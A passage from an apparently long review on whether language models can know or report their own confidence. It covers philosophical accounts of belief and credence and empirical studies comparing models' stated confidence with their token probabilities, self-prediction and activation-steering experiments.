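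Lin and colleagues saw a related problem in 2022. A model could be calibrated, they noted, just by imitating a calibrated person.

Unlike the table, Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) responded to new evidence in the prompt. This makes it a better candidate for knowledge, but the difference is one of degree, because a table with an added column for air pressure would respond to the day's barometer reading.

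### Three meanings of "know"

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. To know that Paris is the capital of France, a person must believe it, have good reason to believe it, and be right.

A token probability applies to the next token, so it is not obviously a belief about anything. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) proposes that a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with alternatives, such as the same claim with Lyon or Marseille in place of Paris. A high probability alone is not enough, because most models give fairly high probabilities to any grammatical sentence.

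The paper also draws on the philosopher Sartwell, who thinks that true belief is enough for knowledge, without separate justification. He excludes lucky guesses by requiring that a belief belong to a system of related beliefs. A single probability can't meet that condition, but many probabilities might if they fit together. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, argue that suitably trained models have coherent degrees of belief. The model that Damani and colleagues trained was less coherent, since its confidence in rival answers could add up to more than 1.

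The justification condition for knowledge is harder for a token probability to meet. A high probability is not in itself a reason to think an answer is true, because the answer may be a common error.

A less demanding definition of knowledge requires only that a true answer come from a reliable process. Token probabilities can meet this definition within limits. In the medical study, GPT-4o's answers were right 98% of the time when the token probability was above the best threshold. But someone who uses the weather table to predict a dry day in the dry season is also right 98% of the time. The reliability of a token probability also depends on the prompt and the type of question, not only on the model.

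Knowledge can also mean a state that guides action. Someone who knows that a road is icy drives more slowly, leaves home earlier and warns other people. A token probability always affects which token the program draws, but to count as knowledge in this sense, it would also have to affect other choices, such as whether to answer, look something up or accept a bet.

### Whether models have credences

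In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers literally mean that models have credences, whether models do have them, and whether current methods could measure them.

Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who call a model confident mean it literally. Researchers describe models as confident about who directed a film, for instance, and not only about which token comes next. Many also want models to be honest about their confidence, which makes sense only if a model's real confidence can differ from a stated figure that happens to be calibrated.

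This claim concerns what researchers mean, not whether they are right, and it may not hold for all of them. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a speaker who had to defend the word "beliefs" in a talk about models' medical decisions. The speaker argued that beliefs help researchers infer the scoring rule behind those decisions. This is closer to how many economists use the term, to mean whichever numbers best represent someone's choices.

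Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They rely on functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays in a system. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that different physical materials can realise the same mental state, so lacking a brain does not rule out a computer having mental states. To have credences, a model needs an internal state that plays the role of a degree of belief.

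Some evidence for such a state comes from classifiers trained on models' activations, which can distinguish true sentences from false ones better than chance. But the model might not use that information as a belief. Keeling and Street note that the classifiers could also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. The experiments also don't show that a model attaches a degree of confidence to each claim.

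Keeling and Street doubt that current methods detect models' credences, even if models have them. When a model states its confidence as a number, a program samples that number at random, so the model might have given a different one. Repeated sampling addresses this problem, but the answer frequencies change with the temperature and with any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. They suggest a temperature of 1 and no exclusions, to match the distribution the model learned in training. They add that nobody has explained why the frequencies should then match the model's credences.

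Token probabilities raise a further problem, because a credence is about a claim and a token is only a piece of text. Researchers need a rule to get from one to the other. Suppose a model, asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.15 and "Probably" 0.20, with 0.05 left for irrelevant tokens. (These figures are invented; the rules are ones that Keeling and Street consider.)

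| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add up all affirmative tokens | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Divide the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals combined | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.80 |

The probability of "Yes" leaves out other ways to agree. Adding up the affirmative tokens gives the claim a probability of 0.60, and adding up the negative tokens gives its denial 0.15, but the two should sum to 1. Dividing each by their total fixes this and is essentially how researchers compute P(True), but it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an opinion about the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 0.20 chance of writing "Probably" with the uncertainty the word expresses. The model may also give different probabilities if the question begins "Is it true that".

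These objections show that a credence is not equal to any of the three figures. They are weaker against the claim that the figures are rough measurements of a credence, because a measurement can be useful even if it is sometimes slightly off.

### Beliefs as predictions of behaviour

Interpretationists don't require researchers to find a particular internal state in order to attribute beliefs and desires to a system. In Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) version of the view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has them. Daniel Dennett had long defended a similar idea. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman and tests how well such predictions work.

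The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked the model 16 separate questions. One called for a probability, two for a rating on a five-point scale, and 13 for a decision.

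Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the model had to act if the probability was above one third. In another, a missed case counted twice as much as a false alarm, and in a third, the model could take a bet that won two points or lost one. Someone who wants only the best average result should choose the same way each time.

Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model takes an action *a* depends on *z*:

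$$\ln\frac{P(a \mid z)}{1-P(a \mid z)} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each decision question has its own *α* and *β*, and *β* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Only *z* can account for connections among a model's 16 answers about the same patient, so if those answers are inconsistent with one another, no value of *z* will predict them well.

For the most capable models, *z* predicted held-out answers with AUROC-like ranking scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices also depended more on the wording, and they often needed stronger belief to act when the decision was presented as a bet.

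For the best models, the single written probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Random sampling is therefore a smaller problem in practice than Keeling and Street's argument suggests, at least for these models and for belief in the interpretationist sense.

However, the belief also depended on the reasoning the model had written. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so two conversations with the same model can lead to different beliefs about the same patient.

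Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. If the weather table also had a rule to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%, a single number would perfectly predict both its forecast and its advice, yet the table would not believe anything.

An interpretationist might accept that the table has a very simple belief. Grzankowski and colleagues note that chess computers may also have beliefs under a definition as broad as Dennett's. If belief requires discomfort at contrary evidence, however, any system without emotions may be excluded. They think how people ordinarily talk about chatbots gives some reason to attribute beliefs to them, unless evidence counts against it, but they urge more caution about consciousness.

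### Questions that experiments can answer

Experiments can test what produces a report of confidence and what the report affects, but they cannot decide which definition of belief to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the early studies by Kadavath, Lin and their colleagues measured only how accurate such reports were, not whether the models had direct access to their internal states or inferred them.

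A model's stated confidence of 90% could come from a common phrase, the difficulty of the topic, the wording of the answer, or internal signals that also shaped the answer. Researchers can change one of these while keeping the others fixed and see whether the stated confidence changes.

Researchers can test whether the reports need access to the model's own states by having a different model predict the figure, or the accuracy of the answer, from the same text. If the second model does equally well, the first has shown no special knowledge of itself. Even if the first does better, researchers still have to find out where its advantage comes from.

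A model's stated probabilities may not guide its behaviour. It might write "40%" and then act exactly as it would have after writing "95%". If the figure reflects a state that the model uses, a change in that state should also change what the model does, such as whether it declines to answer.

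## Whether a model can report its own probabilities when asked

A model's reports about its own probabilities can be checked, unlike its reports about most of its other internal states. A program can read the probability that a model gives to a word, ask the model about the same word, and compare the two. If models can report their own probabilities, their replies should match these readings. A model's replies should also match its own readings better than they match a very similar model's readings. Otherwise, the replies may only reflect what any such model would find likely.

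### Reading a probability and asking about it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" to show the difference between measuring a model's probabilities directly and asking for them. A researcher can give the model this phrase and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next token. The researcher can also put the phrase in a prompt that asks which word is most likely to come next, and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" at the start of the reply. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would produce the same probabilities both times.

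Nothing in how a model works guarantees that the probabilities it reports will match the ones it computes when continuing a text. Given only the start of a sentence about keys, the model continues that sentence. Adding a question about the next word's probabilities changes the input, so the model computes a new distribution. To report the original probabilities, it would have to work out what it would predict from the shorter text and use the result in its reply.

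Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model about them. They used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words (an archer releases an "arrow" or an "interview"), judging whether a sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. They tested three small Flan-T5 models from Google and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The two methods agreed less when the task or the question was less like next-word prediction.

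A model can therefore assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still choose the wrong one when asked. Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They warn against concluding from a wrong reply that a model lacks the knowledge. Reading the probabilities directly is not always more accurate, though. In a small trial in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence 80% of the time when asked, but its probabilities favoured it only 60% of the time.

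Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The direct measure of a model's preference is the difference between the two sentences' logprobs:

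$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2)$$

If the sentences have logprobs of −31.2 and −34.5, the difference is 3.3, so the model gives the grammatical sentence about 27 times the probability of the other. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next example.)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model a question about the sentences, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers, and read the probabilities of those two tokens. They asked twice, with the sentences in opposite orders, because models may favour one position, and averaged the results. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the grammatical sentence's number and 0.3 to the other number in one order, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the opposite order. The differences in logprobs are 0.85 and 0.41, which average 0.63. The model prefers the grammatical sentence by both measures, but much less strongly when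 asked.

All 21 models did better than chance by both measures, but the measures agreed poorly with each other. Song and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each method picks the grammatical sentence for 85 of 100 pairs. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, the methods would agree on about 74.5 pairs, mostly because both are usually right. If they agree on 81, kappa is only 0.25, roughly the value Song and colleagues found across models and questions. So when a model's probabilities favoured the wrong sentence, its reply was only somewhat more likely than usual to be wrong.

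Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate about grammar when their probabilities were measured directly, and larger models were more accurate when asked. Larger models may be better at understanding the questions. A large model's answer about grammar can therefore be more accurate than its probabilities would suggest, so the answer is not a report of those probabilities.

Stated confidence can also have little connection with token probabilities. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) studied translations by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, in which human annotators had marked the errors. The researchers asked for confidence in five ways: a list of doubtful passages, a number for each word, a label such as "fairly certain" for each word, a number for each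 token, and a label for each token.

They then calculated the rank correlation between stated confidence and token probability, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Asking for a number for each word gave the best results, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. Across all methods and languages, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.18. Correlations with entropy were similar.

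The stated scores detected errors about as well as token probability and entropy did, but neither kind of score was reliable. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. Token probability and entropy averaged an F1 of 0.12 to 0.13, the stated scores averaged 0.10 to 0.17, and random guessing averaged 0.04 to 0.06.

The low correlation doesn't by itself mean that the models misreported anything. As with paraphrased answers, a correct word may have a low probability because its synonyms take up some of the probability. Marashian and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in each word, not how probable the word had been. They also asked in a separate prompt, without the cached activations from writing the translation, and did not tell the models that the translation was their own. The study shows that stated confidence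 is a poor substitute for token probability, but it is a weak test of whether a model could report that probability if asked.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A close match between a model's replies and its probabilities would not show that the model used those probabilities to answer, since both might depend on the same general knowledge of English. Comparing the replies with a very different model's probabilities would not show this either.

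Suppose model A answers questions about 100 pairs of sentences. Its twin has the same design and training data but saw the data in a different order, and model B comes from another company. The table shows how many of A's answers match the sentence that each model's probabilities favour. (The figures are invented.)

| | A's own probabilities | The twin's probabilities | B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
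| A has no special access | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| A may have special access | 80 | 70 | 65 |

Comparing only A and B gives the same advantage of 15 answers in both rows. But in the top row, A's answers describe the twin just as well as they describe A, so they contain nothing specific to A. The bottom row would be better evidence that A can access its own probabilities. Some of the difference in that row could still arise because the twin's probabilities differ slightly from A's, so a good test has to account for how similar the models are.

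Song and colleagues correlated the preferences that each of their 21 models stated with the preferences in every model's probabilities, including its own. The main analysis used the 294 pairs of sentences on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since models differ little on easy pairs.

Models' reports matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. The correlation when a model was paired with itself was not significantly different from the correlation when it was paired with a version with a different random seed, its pretrained or post-trained counterpart, or another model from the same family. It was 0.03 higher than the correlation for unrelated models. All the correlations were small, and none exceeded 0.25, even within a model.

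The researchers then measured how similar each pair of models was by correlating their directly measured probabilities. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities. Comparing a model's replies with its own probabilities gave no advantage beyond this similarity. The match was slightly worse than perfect similarity would predict, although this may only mean that a straight line fits the relationship poorly at high similarity.

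The second experiment used simple word prediction, in case judging grammar required a more difficult kind of introspection. It had four sets of 1,000 incomplete sentences, each with two possible last words. For example, a sentence about Van Gogh surprising everyone by proposing could end in "marriage" or "fielder". One set came from Wikipedia and another from news articles published after the models were trained. The third set was the news sentences with each word replaced by a random word of the same part of speech, and the fourth consisted of random words.

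On real sentences, a model's replies may agree with its probabilities because both are correct. The meaningless sets have no right answer, so a model's preferences on them are more likely to be peculiar to it, and agreement there would be better evidence of self-knowledge. On all four sets, a model's replies matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, and the model had no extra advantage in matching its own.

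The strictest comparison used the OLMo models because their developer had released versions that differ only in the random order of their training data. The table shows the average correlation of a model's replies with its own probabilities and with those of other OLMo models, including versions of a different size. The correlations with a model's own probabilities follow from the paper's regression results.

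| Material | Other OLMo models | The same model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs on which models disagreed | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. A larger set of models might reveal a small effect, but the biggest advantage in the table is less than 0.01. An OLMo model's answer about which word or sentence it prefers is about as informative about its siblings as about itself.

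### Describing a whole spread of answers

Token probabilities may be too fine-grained for a model to report, but it might still be able to list the answers it is likely to give. Kirchhof and colleagues tested this with SelfReflect, a score that measures how well a written summary describes a model's answer distribution.

A program samples 50 answers to a question from a model. It then takes another answer from the same model, hides one word, and has a second model, the judge, guess the word twice, once with the 50 samples and once with only the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the guesses should be the same.

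As an invented example, suppose the question is about the main city of France and the hidden word is the city's name. With the samples, the judge might give Paris 0.75, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.10. If the summary says only that the city is Paris, the judge might give Paris 0.97. The distance is then 0.22, the amount of probability that moved to Paris from the other cities. The score averages these distances over many hidden words, answers and questions, and lower is better.

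The researchers tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets, and then tested four reasoning models. They compared four kinds of summary: the model's single most likely answer, a summary of all possible answers, the same summary after step-by-step reasoning, and a summary that the model wrote after seeing 20 of its own sampled answers. The table shows seven of the 20 models, with scores multiplied by 1,000. The last two are reasoning models. They reasoned before writing every summary, so they have no separate figure for summaries after step-by-step reasoning.

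| Model | Most likely answer | All possible answers | With reasoning | After seeing 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | – | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | 104 | – | 89 |

When a model was asked directly to describe its possible answers, its description usually scored no better than its most likely answer, and often worse. No model gained more than two points this way, with or without reasoning. After seeing 20 samples, every model except the smallest wrote descriptions that scored 4 to 14 points higher than its most likely answer. The scores are hard to interpret on their own. For comparison, people who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90 on a smaller set of questions, and the model's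 own summaries scored 88.

A model's most likely answer is hard to improve on as a summary of its answers, because the model often gives the same answer every time. Gemma 3 27B did so for 71% of the questions, and for those questions the single answer is a perfect summary. If the model lists alternatives as well, it describes uncertainty that it doesn't have.

For 36% of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries named several different answers even though its samples all agreed, according to another model that classified the results. The summaries seem to list the answers that were conceivable rather than the ones the model would give. Stating only the most likely answer would instead omit the alternatives for the 46% of questions where the samples differed.

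Samples help because they turn the answer distribution into text. Instead of working out what it would answer, the model only has to read and summarise 20 answers, which language models do well. The summaries also included the correct answer more often than single answers did, 76.0% of the time against 71.3% on one question set. Length may explain some of this difference, since a longer summary can name more candidates. But the summaries written after reasoning were even longer on average and included the correct answer less often, 74.1% of the time.

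Even with a record of its past behaviour, a model may not be the best judge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored predictions of how models behave on tests such as sycophancy tests, which measure the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models' answers to abstract questions about themselves scored 0.04 on average. The score rose to 0.19 when models were given a record of their own measured behaviour, but an outside analyst with the same record scored 0.28.

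### Predicting a later answer

The most favourable recent results come from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) in *Me, Myself, and π*, where π stands for a model's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to what it writes next. They count a model as introspective if it can state a property of its future output without first writing that output. In one task, a model has to name a particular word, such as the second, in the reply it would give to a question. In another, it has to predict how it would settle an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.

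In the other two tasks, the model works back from an output to a prompt. In one, it has to recognise which wording of a question produced a given reply. In the other, it has to write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself must guess. All the models scored above 90% on the clue-writing task, so it hardly separated them.

Naphade and colleagues also had models predict each other's behaviour. On average, a model predicted itself better than other models predicted it. A gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage (p = 0.021). Because the tests need only text, they could include closed models such as GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast.

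However, the comparison doesn't include a very similar model. The other models came mostly from different companies or generations, as in the comparison between A and B above. A model asked for the second word of its reply may come up with a typical reply, which will tend to be in its own style and differ from the one another company's model comes up with. This would give each model an advantage at predicting itself even if none could access its own probabilities.

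The dilemma task comes closer to asking about a distribution. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most. A model answered each dilemma ten times with written reasoning, and each time gave a probability for each option. The average of these is *p*. The researchers also asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning, and separately to give its immediate answer. To measure how far each result was from *p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

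$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gives two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 after reasoning. A prediction of 0.65 and 0.35 has a divergence of about 0.006, and an immediate answer of 0.90 and 0.10 has a divergence of about 0.154. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were.

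The study compares probabilities that GPT-5.2 wrote with each other, not with the token probabilities that a program could read. The model's ability to anticipate what it will say after reasoning is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can report how likely it was to say it.

The improvement may also come from better reasoning about the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention, which determines how strongly the network draws on each earlier token, over more of the text. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's preference between the options. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis. If so, the model predicts its reasoned conclusion by reasoning a little better, without needing any knowledge of its own tendencies.

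### What training can add

Ordinary training rarely checks models' reports of their own probabilities, so a model that fails when first asked may only lack practice. Felix Binder and colleagues had more success with models they trained to predict their own behaviour, although Song and colleagues object that this work did not control for how similar the models were beyond their shared training data.

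In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state how consistently it answers. He pre-registered the study, filing his plan and decision rules before evaluating the model. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence predicted its errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). The entropy of its first answer token predicted them better (0.701), and classifiers trained on its activations did better still (up to 0.837). The network therefore contained much more information about its errors than its stated confidence did.

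Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other questions ten times each. The number of right answers determined the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching it false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right.

The plan failed. After training, the AUROC was 0.509, and accuracy had dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed most of the questions with low targets, so nearly every example taught the model to write 95%.

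He then trained on all 2,000 questions, which he reports as exploratory because he had not pre-registered the change. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above that of the first token's entropy. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence figures reached only 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain.

The trained model almost always reported one of two probabilities. It gave 5% for 494 questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% for 498 questions, of which it got 77.1% right. These reports separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, but they aren't calibrated. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so training changed the model's answers as well as its reported probabilities. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

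The model also probably did not learn to report its consistency. Its targets depended on how many of its sampled answers were right, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as derived from the model's own sampling. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%, even though it had been perfectly consistent. The training therefore rewarded it for recognising questions it tends to get right, much like the P(IK) training of Kadavath and colleagues. Unlike them, Cacioli did not train a second model on the same targets, so the result does not show whether Gemma used any information that another model would lack.

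Naphade and colleagues show how a related skill could arise without direct training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its reply. The model then got better at naming those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although it was never trained to answer that question. The researchers take this as an explanation of how introspection develops. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to connect each question with a word, and also produces that word when asked about its reply. A different model trained on the same examples might learn the same connection.

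### Whether the questions and the models were fair

Another reply to the negative results is that researchers asked the wrong questions. In the grammar experiment of Song and colleagues, five of the eight prompts asked whether a sentence was grammatical, acceptable or better English. Perfect answers to these would reflect the rules of English, not the model's own probabilities. Only the other three asked which sentence the model would produce, and one of those addressed it as a language model.

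This weakens the conclusion somewhat, because the main analysis averages over all the prompts and could hide a small advantage on the questions about the model itself. But agreement between replies and probabilities was low across the prompts, and the word-prediction experiment also included direct questions about what the model was likely to produce. The models could evidently follow the questions, since they did well on those that had a right answer.

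Hu and Levy point out that their prompts contained no worked examples, and that including some might have brought the replies closer to the probabilities. Lin and colleagues had found that 50 examples made GPT-3's stated confidence almost as well calibrated as training did. A fair test would use examples that pair words with the model's measured probabilities, then repeat the comparison with a near-twin model. Without that comparison, replies might improve only because the examples had taught the model how probable such words usually are.

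Song and colleagues concede that larger, closed models might succeed where the ones they tested failed. They found no sign of self-access even when they restricted the analysis to models with at least 70 billion parameters. In the word-prediction experiment, larger models' replies tracked their own probabilities more closely, but also tracked other models' probabilities more closely.

Outsiders can hardly run the same test on closed models. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models at the time. While their paper was under review, OpenAI also stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI and DeepSeek later returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), these lists may be enough to compare "is" with "are", but they will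 often omit the unlikely words that make a sentence ungrammatical. The test also needs a second model that differs only in its random seed, and companies do not usually release one.

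## What a stated confidence is computed from

Stated confidence often matches token probabilities poorly, but that does not explain where the stated figure comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for its source by changing a model's activations while it rated its answers. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence only when the prompt asks for a rating, or computes it while processing the answer and keeps the result for later. They also investigated whether stated confidence is a readout of the answer's token probabilities or a separate evaluation.

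Neuroscientists have long debated a similar question about people and animals. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision. For example, someone who picks the brighter of two lights is confident if that signal strongly favoured one of them. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the decision using partly different information, so a person can realise that a choice was wrong just after making it. The simplest first-order account of a language model is that when it states a confidence of "90%", it is reporting the token probabilities of its answer.

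### Two positions in the prompt

The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question, usually in a few tokens. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and an instruction to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

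The two important positions are the final colon and the line break right after the answer. Activations at each position can depend only on the text up to that point, and the instruction to give a rating comes after the line break. If the activations at the line break encode confidence, the network computed it before the instruction appeared.

(Gemma read its answer back as text, so the activations at the line break would have been the same if another model had written those words. The experiments show how Gemma rates an answer, not whether it has a special view of its own.)

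### Changing the activations

To steer Gemma's confidence ratings, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 answers rated "No chance". Adding the resulting pattern at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon, but in later layers (30 to 35). It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

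Patching tests whether the activations at one position are enough to bring back a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which removed the information about the answer from the network's input. High ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon's activations in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, since the network computes the rating directly from the colon's final activations.

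Noising tests whether the ratings depend on those activations. The researchers left the answer intact but replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers, which partly disrupted the ratings.

The line break might still hold only the content of the answer, which the network evaluates later, at the colon. To test this, the researchers moved activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Swaps between two high-rated or two low-rated answers, a control for the disruption that any foreign activations cause, had smaller effects.

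The swaps are good evidence that the line break carries information general enough to transfer between unrelated questions. That information may not be confidence itself. Swapping and steering would have the same effects if the line break encoded that a topic is familiar and later steps turned familiarity into a high rating.

### The path from the answer to the rating

The researchers also switched off attention between chosen pairs of positions, so the later position could not draw on the earlier one. The table shows roughly how often this changed the first token of the rating. The short prompt asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, and the long prompt listed all ten ratings.

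| What the researchers blocked | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The colon from reading the token after the line break (control) | 10% | 10% |
| The colon from reading the question and answer | 10% | 10% |
| The colon from reading the line break | 21% | No effect |
| The line break from reading the answer | 20% | – |
| All later positions from reading the line break | – | 20% |
| All later positions from reading the answer | – | 70% |
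| The same, except that the line break could still read it | – | 40% |

In the short prompt, information from the answer reaches the line break in layers 22 to 28 and passes from there to the colon in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the direct flow of information from the question and answer to the colon had no more effect than the control, so Gemma does not appear to compute its rating from scratch when asked.

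In the long prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the line break and the colon. The information can presumably pass through them, which would explain why blocking the direct link had no effect. But 40% of the ratings still changed when only the line break could read the answer, so other routes matter too. Information can also pass between positions in earlier layers, before a block takes effect, so a link that seems unimportant in such a test may still matter.

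### What the stored signal contains

The researchers then tried to predict Gemma's ratings with linear formulas. A formula explains 0% of the variance if it does no better than always guessing the average rating, and 100% if it predicts every rating exactly. Six measures based on the answer's logprobs (mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10%. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, the ratings Gemma gave the same questions in another run explained 40%.

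Gemma's ratings are therefore not a report of its token probabilities. They were also slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean logprob of the answer.

The rating depends causally on activations that the network computed from the particular answer before the request for a rating appeared. These results therefore also count against the idea that the rating is merely a phrase that often follows such a request. A sceptic can still deny that this dependence amounts to judgement.

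Kumaran and colleagues favour a second-order account, in which the network evaluates how well the answer fits the question. They point out that steering, patching and noising had no effect at the last token before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. But the 38% shows only that something other than logprobs contributes to the rating. Showing that the network evaluates its answer would take a stricter test, such as whether it can detect errors that its token probabilities do not reveal.

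Token probabilities may themselves be a good first-order signal. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. It measured confidence as the absolute difference between the logits of the two possible answers.

First-order theory predicts that, in such choices, confidence is higher in easy cases than in hard ones when the choice is right, but lower when it is wrong. Suppose the evidence for the right option has a strength of 0.5 in hard cases and 2 in easy ones, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises or lowers it. The sign of the total decides the choice, and its size is the confidence. Right choices then have an average confidence of 1.0 in hard cases and 2.1 in easy ones, while wrong choices have 0.64 and 0.37. Confidence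 in easy errors is low because only very strong noise can cause them, and it usually only just outweighs the evidence.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern in all three visual tasks. On the contrast task, each unit of evidence raised the logit difference by 8.08 for right answers and lowered it by 1.11 for wrong ones. The pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning, although the logit difference still helped predict which answers were right.

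Any information that stated confidence adds to the token probabilities may concern something other than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models rate their confidence in their answers and later choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. Token probabilities showed no such difference on average.

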